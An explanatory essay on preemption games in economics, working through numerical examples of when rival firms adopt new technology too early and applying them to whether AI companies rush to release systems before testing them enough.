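# Preemption games and premature technology adoption: does the fear of losing an AI lead cause early deployment?

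## What adopting too early means

A preemption game is a contest in which moving before a rival is worth more than moving after it. Each side would gain by waiting, but neither can count on the other to wait, so both may move sooner than either would alone. Economists have studied such contests since the 1960s, chiefly to explain when firms adopt new technology. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the idea to ask whether AI companies release powerful systems before testing them enough because they fear a competitor will release first. Adoption is "too early" only relative to some other date, and the simplest one to use is the date a firm would choose if it had no competitors.

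### Buying a machine that is getting cheaper

New technology often sits unused for years. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the economic theory, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking. It was available from 1949, but the first big American producer to adopt it waited until 1964. The furnace accounted for only 12.2 per cent of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80 per cent by 1980. Such delay can be sensible. Adoption requires spending money at the start, which a firm rarely gets back if it changes its mind, and the equipment may later become cheaper or better. The cost of waiting is the income the firm forgoes in the meantime. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) analyses the general problem of when to start an irreversible project.

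Economists compare money at different dates by discounting it to its present value. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, 100 today grows to 110 in a year, so 110 next year has a present value of 100. An income of 12 a year for ever has a present value of 120, because 120 in the bank would yield 12 a year.

Suppose a machine saves its owner 12 a year forever. At 10% interest, those savings are worth 120 when the machine is bought. It costs 100 now, 90 in a year, and 85, 83 and 82 in the years after that. A firm that buys now gains 20. A firm that buys in year 2 gains 35, which is worth about 29 today, and no other date does better. With each year of waiting, the firm loses 12 in savings but gains the fall in price plus the interest on the money it has not yet spent. From year 1 to year 2 the gain is 5 plus 9, which is more than 12, so the firm waits. From year 2 to year 3 it is 2 plus 8.5,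 which is less than 12, so the firm buys in year 2.

### Barzel's race

That calculation leaves out the possibility that someone else will get there first, which the economist Yoram Barzel added in *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968). The usual worry was, and still is, that inventors do too little because they capture only part of the benefit of their work. Barzel identified a reason they might instead innovate too early. As the legal scholar Abramowicz summarises the argument in *Patent Auctions*, an inventor who could keep others out would wait for demand to grow, but one who cannot will go ahead as soon as the innovation just breaks even, because a rival will take the opportunity from anyone who holds out for a profit.

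Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* recast it as a story about land, with numbers close to Barzel's. Some farmers in the East want an empty plot in the West, which will belong permanently to whoever occupies it first. The resources needed to farm it earn 200 a year in the East. In the West their annual earnings would rise by 10 each year, reaching 200 in year *t*, so the best time to move is year *t*.

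But a plan by everyone to wait until *t* is not an equilibrium, meaning a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Any one farmer could move at *t* − 1, lose 10 that year, and own all the later surplus. Another farmer, foreseeing this, would move at *t* − 2 and accept a loss of 20, then 10. The same reasoning pushes the move earlier until the losses equal the later surplus. At a discount rate of 10 per cent this happens at *t* − 10. Valued at year *t*, the surplus from then on is worth 1,100, and ten years of early farming cost exactly 1,100. The land ends up farmed, but the winner is no richer than if the West had not existed, and ten years of better work in the East are lost.

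Economists call profit above what is needed to make an action worthwhile "rent", and they call its loss in a scramble of this kind "rent dissipation". Haddock finds the same waste in students who queue before dawn for free football tickets. He distinguishes it from the effects of ordinary competition, in which a new firm entering a monopolist's market benefits buyers more than it hurts the monopolist. Nobody receives what a farmer gives up by moving West ten years too soon.

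How early the winner moves therefore depends heavily on the rule for awarding the prize. If the government owned the plot and auctioned it, the bidders would compete in money, the surplus would go to the treasury, and the winner would have no reason to move before *t*. Barzel had suggested something similar for inventions. Kitch's *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* reports that Barzel compared technical knowledge to fisheries, public roads and pools of oil, all of which people use up too fast when nobody controls them. A title that expires also makes the race end later, because the winner stands to collect less after *t* and so will bear smaller early losses to win.

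In Barzel's race, only one firm can win the prize. Rival firms considering a new machine can both buy it, and the first to buy gets only a first-mover advantage, a period of lower costs or better products during which it takes business from the other. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two such firms, the threat of preemption can still leave the first no better off than the second.

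### Too early for whom?

Haddock's farmers are early by any standard, since the example includes only the farmers. If it also included a competitor who loses business and customers who pay lower prices, at least three dates could reasonably be considered the right one.

Suppose that 2 of the 12 the machine's owner gains each year come at a competitor's expense, and that customers gain another 12 through lower prices. The same year-by-year comparison then gives different answers depending on whose gains and losses are counted.

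| Whose gains count | Gain per year | Best time to buy |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, with no rival threatening to move first | 12 | Year 2 |
| The buyer and its competitor jointly | 10 | Year 3 |
| Society: both firms and their customers | 22 | Now |

If the threat of a rival hurries the purchase to year 1, the buyer moves a year too early for its own good, two years too early for the two firms together, and a year too late for society. The industry's complaint about a ruinous race can therefore be accurate without giving a government a reason to slow anyone down.

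Barzel's conclusion that competition brings innovation too early for society assumes that the innovator captures the whole social benefit. Abramowicz notes that Barzel called this assumption "quite strong". If the innovator captures only part of the benefit, competition still hastens innovation but the smaller reward delays it, so the net effect could go either way. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, counts the race itself as a benefit, because patents obtained earlier also expire earlier and the public gets free use of the invention sooner.

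*Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition* (Milliou and Petrakis, 2009) gives the fullest comparison of the benchmarks. It models two firms that can each adopt a cost-cutting technology whose price falls over time. Industry profit is highest when both firms wait a long time and adopt together, but that date is later than is best for society unless the technology cuts costs drastically. When the firms can commit to a date in advance, the first adoption always comes too late for society, because the adopter cannot capture all of its customers' gains. The first adoption comes too early only when the firms cannot commit and their products are close substitutes, so that much of the adopter's gain is business taken from the other firm. This last result comes from numerical simulations that assume one particular path for the technology's falling price, so it shows only that adoption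 can come too early under these conditions.

In other models too, preemption makes the first firm adopt earlier than the firms would choose together. In *Networks, options and preemptions*, when the firms adopt one after the other, the first adopts too early under preemption, whereas without it the first would adopt at the cooperative date. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that fear of a rival can make firms patent too soon and cut short research that would have improved the invention, though they also identify forces that make firms patent too late.

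Adoption can also affect outsiders other than customers. Suppose the machine does 12 a year of damage to the neighbours. Society's gain drops from 22 to 10, its best date moves from now to year 3, and the purchase in year 1 becomes two years too early for society as well. Whether a race is good or bad for the public therefore depends heavily on how the technology affects people who neither sell nor buy it. Those effects are minor for most factory equipment, but most of the argument about AI concerns them.

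### The question about AI

Delaying the release of a newly trained AI system gives testers time to find faults and engineers time to repair them. This reduces the harm that the release might do, but it doesn't lower a purchase price, because the developer has already paid for the training. The developer would bear some of the harm, through lost customers or lawsuits, and everybody else would bear the rest.

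If this developer is ahead of its competitors, its lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. It expects the lead to shrink as rivals make their own progress, copy its methods or obtain its secrets. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that this is normal in AI, where a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

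The developer can release the system now, while nobody else can offer anything as good, or use the lead to test it. If it were sure of staying six months ahead, it could test for five and still be first, but it cannot be sure. The risk can be described by a hazard rate, which here is the chance per unit of time that the lead ends, given that it has not ended yet. With a hazard rate of 10 per cent a month, the lead has a 53 per cent chance of lasting six months and a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year. The question is whether this risk makes the developer release earlier than it would with a secure lead, and whether the release is then also too early for the public.

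Leading AI companies face this choice now. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who say that AI's power is outpacing human control over it dangerously fast. Their accounts show that leading companies hold systems that some of their own staff think it unwise to release, though we cannot infer from the staff's fears what the companies will do, or why.

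A company can rush to deploy a system, which puts it into use, or rush to develop a more capable one, and it can do much of the second without the first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this gap in a model of two AI firms, in which new capabilities become visible, and produce profit and risk, only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly. Recent policy proposals also treat development and deployment separately. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a company should have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, liked the idea but wanted the company to release the model to the public during the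 wait, which would slow development and speed up deployment.

### Three reasons to hurry

A developer that releases early may simply be impatient. Say that release today is worth 100 to it, and that a year of testing would raise this to 115. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, 115 in a year is worth about 105 now, and the developer tests. At 20 per cent it is worth about 96, and the developer releases. No rival comes into it. (A high discount rate can have the opposite effect on the buyer of a machine, who gains more by putting off the payment. The AI developer has already made its payment.)

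Patient developers may also release early because they fear that a rival will move first, which is preemption in the strict sense. If the discount rate stays at 10 per cent but there is a 30 per cent chance that a competitor releases during the year of testing and cuts the value of the developer's own system to 60, testing is worth about 90 on average, and the developer releases at once. The stakes need not be commercial. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if the winner of a race could turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, otherwise responsible actors might cut corners on safety to avoid coming second.

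A developer may also hurry because it thinks its rival is more dangerous than itself, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls "benevolent preemption". Suppose a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent if it releases today, 2 per cent if it tests for a year, and 10 per cent if a less careful competitor releases first. If it is convinced that the competitor will release within the year, and that only the first release matters, then releasing today looks safest, even if it expects no profit from being first. But two developers can each believe this of the other, and then both hurry although at most one of them is right. The paper cites as an example Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards. That is a milder claim than the one in the model, since a company can want influence over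 standards without thinking that a competitor's release would end in catastrophe. Hostility is a different motive, because a state can hate to see an enemy win without believing that the enemy is careless. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a model of two states, treats enmity between them as a separate influence on how much risk they accept.

An early release looks the same from outside whichever of these motives lies behind it, but developers with different motives would respond differently to a change in their rival's situation. Suppose a law made both companies test for a year. The impatient developer would be worse off, while the one that feared its rival would benefit because it could test without falling behind. The developer that distrusted its rival's safety work would care whether the year of testing made the rival's system safer, and a guarantee of its own market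 share would not satisfy it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a news report on a study by Bueno de Mesquita, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why heads of AI companies call for regulation while they spend billions on the race: common rules would relieve some of the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. Support for regulation is still weak evidence that a company fears falling behind, since it may also favour rules that it expects to burden its competitors more.

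## Theory: the Fudenberg–Tirole model with numbers

Economists have analysed the fear of a rival more fully than the other two motives, starting with a model in which nobody rushes. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two identical firms deciding when to buy a cost-cutting technology. Waiting makes the purchase cheaper, but the firm that buys first can profit at the other's expense. Each firm picks its date at the start and keeps to it whatever the other does. Hoppe points out that this in effect assumes news travels infinitely slowly, so neither firm learns of the other's purchase in time to change its plans.

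### Dates chosen in advance

Suppose a machine costs 100 today and its price falls by 10 per cent a year. The discount rate is also 10 per cent. Both rates apply continuously, so the price after a year is 90.5, not 90. A firm without the machine earns nothing in this market. A firm with the only machine earns 10 a year. Once both firms own one, each earns 4 a year because they compete.

Waiting a year to buy the machine saves a firm about 20 per cent of the price, half in interest and half because the price falls. The firm should therefore wait until this saving no longer exceeds the yearly profit the machine would add, which happens when the price is five times that profit. The first machine adds 10 a year, so the first firm buys at a price of 50, in year 6.9. The second machine adds only 4 a year, so the second firm buys at 20, in year 16.1.

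To make the firms' payoffs comparable, all values from here on are present values at year 0. The first firm pays 50, which is worth 25. In return it gets 10 a year until year 16.1, worth 30, and 4 a year after that, worth 8, so it gains 13. The second firm pays 20, worth 4, for an income worth 8, so it gains 4.

Two identical firms with the same information thus buy nine years apart, and one does three times as well as the other. Economists call this spread of adoption dates "diffusion". Reinganum (1981) showed in a companion article, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, that diffusion persists even with infinitely many firms, as long as each adoption makes the next one less valuable. She attributed it to strategic behaviour. Quirmbach later attributed it simply to the falling value of each further adoption, and Petrakis (1994) agrees in *Technology Diffusion in a Differentiated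 Industry*. The example supports Quirmbach, because each firm can find its date from the profit its own machine adds, without trying to outwit anyone.

The second firm would rather have been first, but it would not gain by buying just before year 6.9. The first firm has committed to its date and would still buy on schedule, so the two would share the market almost at once. The second firm would have paid 50 for an income of 4 a year, a loss worth 5 today. If it waits until year 16.1, it makes a gain worth 4 today.

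### What changes when firms can react

Fudenberg and Tirole removed the commitment, so each firm sees at once what the other has done and can change its plans. If one firm buys just before year 6.9, the other no longer buys on schedule. With a rival already in the market, the machine would add only 4 a year, so the second firm waits until the price falls to 20. The first firm gains 13 from overtaking because this delay leaves it alone in the market for more than nine years.

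Call the first firm to buy the leader and the second the follower. Let *x* be the value today of 1 received in year *t*, which is exp(−0.1*t*). It is 1 now, 0.5 in year 6.9 and 0.2 in year 16.1. Since the price falls at the same rate as the discount factor, the price in year *t* is 100*x* and its present value is 100*x*². A firm's payoff then depends on when the first purchase happens and on who makes it:

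- Leading in year *t* brings 10 a year until the follower buys in year 16.1, worth 100(*x* − 0.2), then 4 a year, worth 8, and costs 100*x*². The total is 100*x* − 100*x*² − 12.
- Following pays 4, whenever the leader bought.
- If both firms buy in year *t*, each gets 4 a year from then on, and the payoff is 40*x* − 100*x*².

These formulas for leading and following apply to any first purchase up to year 16.1. After that date a follower would buy immediately.

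| First purchase | Price | Leading | Following | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | −12 | 4 | −60 |
| Year 1 | 90 | −3.4 | 4 | −45.7 |
| Year 2.2 | 80 | 4 | 4 | −32 |
| Year 4 | 67 | 10.1 | 4 | −18.1 |
| Year 6.9 | 50 | 13 | 4 | −5 |
| Year 10 | 37 | 11.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Year 16.1 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both firms would like to lead in year 6.9, when leading is worth 13. If one of them plans to, the other can buy slightly earlier and take nearly all of that value. The first firm, foreseeing this, would buy a little earlier still. In year 4 leading is still worth 10.1, far more than following, so the same reasoning applies. It stops in year 2.2, the preemption date, which is the earliest date at which leading is worth as much as following. Both are then worth 4. Before that date, a firm would rather follow later than lead.

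In equilibrium, then, one firm buys in year 2.2 at a price of 80 and the other in year 16.1 at a price of 20, and both gain 4. Economists call this rent equalization. Either firm is equally likely to be the leader, and neither has reason to envy the other. (The result is for two identical firms that know each other's situation; with three or more it can fail.)

The threat brings the first purchase forward by 4.7 years but doesn't change the date of the second, because the follower's date depends only on the price and on the 4 a year it expects. The race therefore lengthens the time during which only one firm has the machine from 9 years to 14.

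A firm that knew it would never have a competitor would also buy in year 6.9, and would gain 25. If it knew a competitor would arrive in year 16.1, its gain would fall to 13, but it would still buy in year 6.9 because buying sooner would not delay the competitor. In this model, the first buyer hurries only because the competitor might buy first. This threat of preemption is easy to confuse with ordinary competition in practice, since a firm facing one usually faces the other.

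### When both firms wait

The same reasoning can lead to a very different result if the firms already earn something in the market. In this example, the price and the discount rate are unchanged, but each firm earns 4 a year before either adopts. A lone adopter earns 11 and cuts the other firm's profit to 2. Once both have adopted, each earns 8.

It is still best to buy when the price has fallen to five times the added yearly profit. A leader adds 7 a year to its profit, so its best price is 35, which comes in year 10.5. A follower adds 6, from 2 to 8, so it buys at 30, in year 12.0. If the firms adopt together, each adds only 4, from 4 to 8, so their best common date is year 16.1, when the price is 20.

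Leading before year 12.0 now pays 31 + 70*x* − 100*x*², and following pays 49 − 20*x*. Following now pays more the later the leader moves, because the follower spends less time earning 2 a year. The two payoffs are equal at *x* = 0.6, in year 5.1, when each firm gets 37. The race leaves both firms poorer than if the machine had never existed, since each would then have kept earning 4 a year, worth 40.

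If both firms wait until year 16.1 and adopt together, each gets 44. A firm that adopted earlier on its own would do best at year 10.5, but it would get only 43.25. So joint late adoption is also an equilibrium.

The reason is that the rival follows so soon. A firm that buys in year 10.5 instead of year 16.1 pays 35 for the machine instead of 20, which costs it an extra 8.25 in present value. It earns an extra 7 a year while it is the only adopter, but that lasts only a year and a half and is worth 3.5. After the rival buys, the firm earns an extra 4 a year until year 16.1, which is worth another 4. The total gain of 7.5 is less than the added cost of 8.25.

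This depends on the rival being able to react. If the rival had irrevocably committed to adopting in year 16.1, a firm that bought in year 10.5 would be the only adopter for more than five years and would get 46.25. Waiting together would then fail, which is why Reinganum's firms must adopt at different dates. The ability to react makes overtaking profitable in the first example, where the overtaken firm holds back, but unprofitable in the second, where it catches up. Quick reactions can therefore speed up or slow down the first adoption, depending on whether the overtaken rival would hold back or catch up.

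In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, joint late adoption can be an equilibrium when the gain from preemption is small enough. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, checks this by comparing the most a firm can get by leading alone with the most it can get by adopting jointly. The paper uses an exponentially falling price, as these examples do. In the first example the two payoffs are 13 and 4, so only preemption is possible. In the second they are 43.25 and 44, so joint late adoption is also possible. Hendricks notes that this is likely when the follower would not delay for long.

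Joint late adoption also requires that firms have something to lose when a rival adopts first. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, rule it out by assuming that a firm's profit before it adopts does not change when a rival adopts. The first example fits their assumption, since a firm without the machine earns nothing either way. A follower there does as well as a firm that waits with its rival until year 16.1, and a leader that adopts at its best date does better than a follower, so one of the firms would always adopt earlier instead of waiting.

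### Which outcome should we expect?

The second example has many equilibria. The firms could both wait until any agreed date from year 12.5 to year 16.1, or they could race, with one of them buying in year 5.1. Each firm does best to wait if it expects its rival to wait, and to race if it expects its rival to race. So the numbers alone don't determine whether the firms will adopt too early.

Fudenberg and Tirole thought that firms would settle on the equilibrium that is best for both. Following them, Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, call this equilibrium a natural focal point, an outcome that people pick because it stands out. This seems reasonable for two firms that understand each other well. But it relies on an assumption from outside the model about what sensible managers would do, and it requires each firm to trust the other's good sense. The gap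 between the two outcomes is large here, 44 against 37, but a firm that waits also loses if its rival then goes first.

Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, found equilibria with milder distrust that Fudenberg and Tirole had missed. The firms intend to wait together, but from some earlier date each thinks the other might buy at any moment. The risk of coming second exactly cancels the gain from waiting for a lower price, so each firm is willing either to buy or to wait. If this begins in year 8 of the second example, the rival's hazard rate of buying has to start at about 40 per cent a year and fall to zero by year 10.5. Each firm can then expect about 42.3, which is much better than the race but worse than waiting with confidence.

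### Moving at the same instant

In the first example, we argued that one firm buys in year 2.2, but we didn't explain why the other doesn't buy at the same moment, which would cost each of them 32. It also isn't obvious why the first firm should buy in year 2.2, when following pays just as much and leading would pay more a little later.

The answer to the second question must be that if the firm hesitated, its rival would buy immediately afterwards. In a game played month by month, that means next month. In continuous time there is no next moment, because between any two moments there is always another. Economists like continuous time because the mathematics is simpler and firms can in fact buy on any day they choose, but here it leaves no definite date for the rival's purchase.

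Letting firms choose their dates at random, the usual remedy, doesn't produce an equilibrium with preemption either. Each firm would face some hazard rate of being overtaken, and that rate has to be high enough for the risk of coming second to offset the gain from waiting. Near the preemption date, year 2.2, a firm loses almost nothing by coming second, so the rate must be enormous: about 365 a year one day after that date, about 8,760 a year one hour after it, and higher without limit closer to it. At such rates, a firm that hasn't bought at year 2.2 is certain to buy within any interval after it, however short. Both firms would in effect buy at year 2.2 for certain, and each would lose 32.

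Fudenberg and Tirole therefore let each firm choose a probability of trying to buy at each instant, as well as a distribution of dates. If neither firm has bought by a moment when both would like to lead, they play repeated rounds, with no time passing, until at least one has bought. In each round, each firm tries to buy with its chosen probability. Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, compare this to two people deciding whether to grab a dollar from a table, where a person who grabs alone gets the dollar but both are worse off if they grab together.

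Each firm must try with a probability that leaves its rival indifferent between trying and holding back. If *L*, *F* and *M* are the payoffs from leading, following and moving together, this probability is (*L* − *F*)/(*L* − *M*). Suppose neither firm in the first example had bought by year 6.9. Then *L* is 13, *F* is 4 and *M* is −5, so the probability is 9/18, or one half. It is equally likely that one firm leads, the other leads, or both buy. A firm's expected payoff from the scramble is therefore the average of 13, 4 and −5, which is 4, the same as the payoff from following. So a firm cannot profit by waiting for the best date and hoping to win the scramble.

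At the preemption date *L* equals *F*, and the probability shrinks to zero. The chance that both firms buy by mistake also shrinks to zero, and each firm's chance of leading becomes one half. Exactly one firm therefore buys in year 2.2, as the simpler argument required. Both firms could still buy by mistake if the game starts late. If the machine first came on the market at a price of 50, for example, the firms would be in the position just described from the start, with a one-in-three chance of both buying.

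Smirnov and Wait avoid the difficulty by assuming that if both firms try to move at the same instant, one is chosen at random and the other may then reconsider. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler note that with two firms, this leads to the same equilibrium. The assumption is simpler, but it rules out costly simultaneous moves. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) develops a way to represent several reactions within one instant, partly to settle questions left open in 1985.

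Fudenberg and Tirole justified their device as what happens when the time between moves becomes very short, but they illustrated this only with a simpler game. Steg supplied the proof by showing that if firms can move only at fixed intervals, there is just one equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy. As the intervals shrink, this equilibrium approaches the preemption outcome in Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 paper.

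Steg shows, however, that joint late adoption is not an exact equilibrium if firms can act only at fixed intervals, no matter how short. Suppose the firms in the second example could act only once a month and had agreed to adopt in year 16.1. One firm could gain about 0.05, on a payoff of 44, by buying a month earlier, because the other could not respond until the agreed date. Knowing this, the other would buy two months early, and the agreement would unravel back to a race. Waiting together is an equilibrium again if firms ignore gains that are small enough.

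Real firms are unlikely to give up 7 to gain 0.05. But the temptation to break the agreement grows with the time the rival takes to respond. If the rival needed a year to notice and react, breaking the agreement a year early would bring in about 0.6. Joint waiting is therefore most believable where firms can see each other's moves and respond quickly.

### Equal payoffs and wasted ones

Rent equalization means that the leader ends up no better off than the follower, but both may still gain. In Barzel's race the winner gained nothing because coming second was worth nothing. In the first example a firm can always gain 4 by following, so it won't lead for a smaller gain. The race therefore eliminates only the extra 9 from being first. The leader pays 80 instead of 50, which costs 39 more in present value, for a longer period as the only adopter that is worth 30 more.

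The payoff from adopting second therefore limits how early the first firm adopts. Varying only the yearly profit that each firm earns once both have the machine shows how large this effect is. The best adoption date for a leader that faces no threat of preemption is year 6.9 in every case.

| Yearly profit once both have adopted | Follower buys | Unthreatened leader's payoff | First purchase under threat | Payoff to each under threat |
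|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Year 12.0 | 13 | Year 3.6 | 9 |
| 4 | Year 16.1 | 13 | Year 2.2 | 4 |
| 2 | Year 23.0 | 17 | Year 1.1 | 1 |
| 0 | Never | 25 | Now | 0 |

The firms' payoffs under threat are equal in every row, but only the last row has complete dissipation. The follower there earns nothing, so a firm will pay 100 today for an income worth exactly 100. Firms adopt earlier and keep less profit when they expect fiercer competition afterwards.

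It is plausible for a market to have no prize for second place. If two firms sell identical products at identical cost and compete on price, each undercuts the other until the profit is gone. Riordan and Salant (1994) found that when firms competing on price can adopt one improvement after another, a single firm makes all the adoptions and its profits have a present value of zero. This result need not hold when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, which usually leaves both with some profit. Similarly, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler report that in earlier work by Gilbert and Harris on firms that add capacity in large lumps, profits can vanish when firms see each other's investments and survive when they don't.

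At the other extreme, the threat of preemption may have little effect. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's two-firm example, a machine's price starts at 20,000 and falls by 24 per cent a year. A lone adopter earns 440 a year, and once both firms have adopted, each earns 300. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, their equations imply that the threat of preemption moves the first purchase only from year 11.4 to year 10.1 and lowers the leader's payoff from about 611 to about 577. Few managers could pick the best date to within a year even without a rival.

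In the second example, by contrast, the payoff of 37 under preemption is below the 40 the firms would have earned with no machine. Dissipation can thus be more than complete, because the leader's purchase destroys part of the profit the follower was already making. A firm in this position may reasonably complain about having to buy, even though it would do even worse if it let its rival lead in year 5.1 and then failed to follow.

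None of these examples includes customers, so we cannot use them to judge whether the early purchase is also too early for society. Petrakis adds customers and finds that the right policy depends on how easily firms can change their plans. If changing them is very hard, as in Reinganum's model, a subsidy to the first adopter helps. If it is easy and the firms' products are close enough substitutes, a tax on the new technology can make the public better off.

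## Theory: conditions that weaken or reverse the rush

In the first example, the threat of a rival brought the first purchase forward from year 6.9 to year 2.2. That example has exactly two firms, each sure that the other could buy at any moment, and a machine that is certain to work and changes only in price. Much of the later theory drops one of these assumptions. This usually weakens the rush, sometimes only slightly, and under some conditions each firm would rather let the other go first.

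### A third firm

Suppose a third firm could also buy the machine. A lone owner still earns 10 a year and two owners still earn 4 each, but three owners would earn 2 each. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler solve games like this by working backwards. The last firm has no rival left to preempt, so it waits for its best date, year 23.0. The other two firms both want to avoid coming last, and their race for second place brings the second purchase forward from year 16.1 to year 12.0. Buying first is then less attractive because the leader has the market to itself for less time, which delays the first purchase from year 2.2 to year 3.6. Each firm ends up with 1 instead of 4.

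If two owners earn almost as much as one, competition to be the second buyer can remove the incentive to buy first. For example, if two owners earn 6.5 each, the race for second place ends in year 6.0, at a price of 55. A firm that bought sooner would be the only owner for a while, but at that price waiting a year saves about 11, more than the 10 a lone owner earns. Two firms therefore buy together in year 6.0, whereas without the third firm the first purchase would have come in year 3.9. A third firm can also make the first purchase earlier. If two owners earn 9 each, it moves that purchase from year 6.0 to year 2.2.

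Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler call these joint purchases clusters. In their example, the first two firms adopt together if each adopter earns 440 when there is one, 300 when there are two and 150 when there are three, but separately if the 300 drops to 240. Clusters are easy to mistake for imitation. Preemption alone could explain why banks bought cash machines, and grocers bought scanners, sooner after a rival had done so, but earlier researchers concluded that firms were learning from each other or benefiting from each other's purchases.

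Rent equalization can fail with three or more firms, but it holds in these examples because the timing of earlier purchases doesn't matter to a later buyer. Even then, it fails if the machine is cheap enough at the start for some firms to buy immediately, since those firms do better than the rest.

The outcome is worst for the firms when there are more of them than the market can support. Suppose a third machine would earn nothing, so that three firms compete for two places. The firm left out gets nothing, so they compete until the other two get nothing either. The first purchase comes in year 5.1, almost three years later than with two firms, and the second in year 9.2. A late first adoption therefore does not prove that the firms have avoided a wasteful race.

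### Doubts about the rival

In the basic model, a firm that lets year 2.2 pass without buying expects its rival to buy immediately. Hendricks changes this by supposing that some firms are imitators, which lack the staff or equipment to adopt first but can copy a firm that has. The others are innovators, and each firm knows only its own type. If an innovator lets the date pass, its rival will think it is probably an imitator and will see less need to hurry. This makes waiting profitable, so innovators cannot all be certain to buy in year 2.2. In equilibrium they hold off for a while and then buy at random dates up to year 6.9, and the longer a firm goes without buying, the more likely its rival thinks it is to be an imitator.

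Hendricks concludes that firms avoid full dissipation even if their doubts are arbitrarily small. This is correct, but when the doubts are small, the amount saved may be small too. Suppose each firm in the first example thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is an imitator. An innovator that waits until year 6.9 gets 13 if its rival is an imitator and 4 otherwise, because the rival has already bought. Its average payoff is 4.9. It must do equally well at every date on which it might buy, so its equilibrium payoff is also 4.9, only 0.9 more than without the doubt. Innovators start buying in year 2.4 instead of year 2.2.

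Doubt about whether the rival is an imitator delays innovators more when the payoff from following also rises with time, because an innovator then loses less by coming second. Hendricks approximates the delay for payoffs that rise steadily. Innovators hold back for a fraction *q*^((*a* − *b*)/*a*) of the time between the preemption date and the leader's best date, where *q* is the chance that the rival is an imitator, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the payoffs from leading and following rise. If the payoff from following doesn't rise at all, as in the first example, a 5 per cent chance that the rival is an imitator holds innovators back for 5 per cent of that time. If it rises four-fifths as fast as the payoff from leading, the same chance holds them back for 55 per cent of it.

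### Secret progress

Firms may also know that a rival is capable but not how much progress it has made. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve an invention at random moments and keep the improvements secret. The race ends when one of them patents. Until then, each firm knows only that its rival hasn't patented yet, which becomes less reassuring over time.

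To see why, suppose a rival makes one improvement a year on average and will patent after the third. If it hasn't patented after one year, there is a 20 per cent chance that it needs just one more improvement. That chance rises to 53 per cent after three years without a patent and 82 per cent after ten. Each firm therefore becomes more afraid of losing and will patent a less valuable invention, and the fear is justified because both firms lower their standards.

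When firms keep their progress secret, the standards fall only gradually, so the race lasts longer and produces a better invention. If progress were public, each firm would see when the other was close to patenting, and the standards would collapse at once, as in the basic model. In a related model by Lambrecht and Perraudin, each firm's costs are private, and firms invest later than the break-even point but earlier than a monopolist would.

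Secrecy therefore helps the competing firms, but they still patent too early for their joint profit if the loser's payoff doesn't depend on the quality of the winner's invention. The public may prefer the faster race, because secrecy delays disclosure of inventions. Another version of *Preemption Games with Private Information* finds that duplicated research by the two firms is likely to be the main waste early in a race, and premature patenting the main waste later.

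In this model, a research subsidy delays patenting because it makes staying in the race cheaper, while a subsidy for adopting an innovation speeds up adoption. Stronger patents raise both the reward for patenting now and the value of a further improvement, so firms patent later if research is expensive enough compared with developing the invention. Leaks and industrial espionage lead firms to patent earlier, on smaller advances.

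Secrecy can also keep a race going. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, firms observe each other's research only after a lag, so a firm that has fallen behind can catch up before the leader responds. This gives it a reason to continue when it might otherwise give up.

### When the later product is better

The follower in the basic model gets the same machine for less money, but in *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) it gets a better product. Quality improves steadily at no cost, and each firm enters the market once, with whatever quality is available at the time. The first firm to enter has a temporary monopoly, then must compete against a better product.

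As in the basic model, following is worth more than leading very early on, and a race starts if leading becomes worth more before the leader's best entry date. If that happens only after the best date, neither firm tries to enter before the other. One enters at its best date and earns its full monopoly profit, while the other keeps improving its product and earns more in total. Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium. The first firm would rather be second, but waiting wouldn't help because its rival won't go first. The established firm may well be the one that goes first. A new product would eat into its existing sales, so its best entry date is later than a newcomer's, and the newcomer can let its own best date pass and wait for the incumbent to enter.

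How often this would happen is less clear. In Dutta and colleagues' worked example, customers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and the paper shows that maturation requires these differences to be large enough. Its formulas imply that the keenest customers must value quality about 30 times as much as the least keen. Even then, the second firm earns at most about 3.5 per cent more than the first. Hoppe reports that if customers can also choose to buy nothing and quality improves without cost, the game is always a race.

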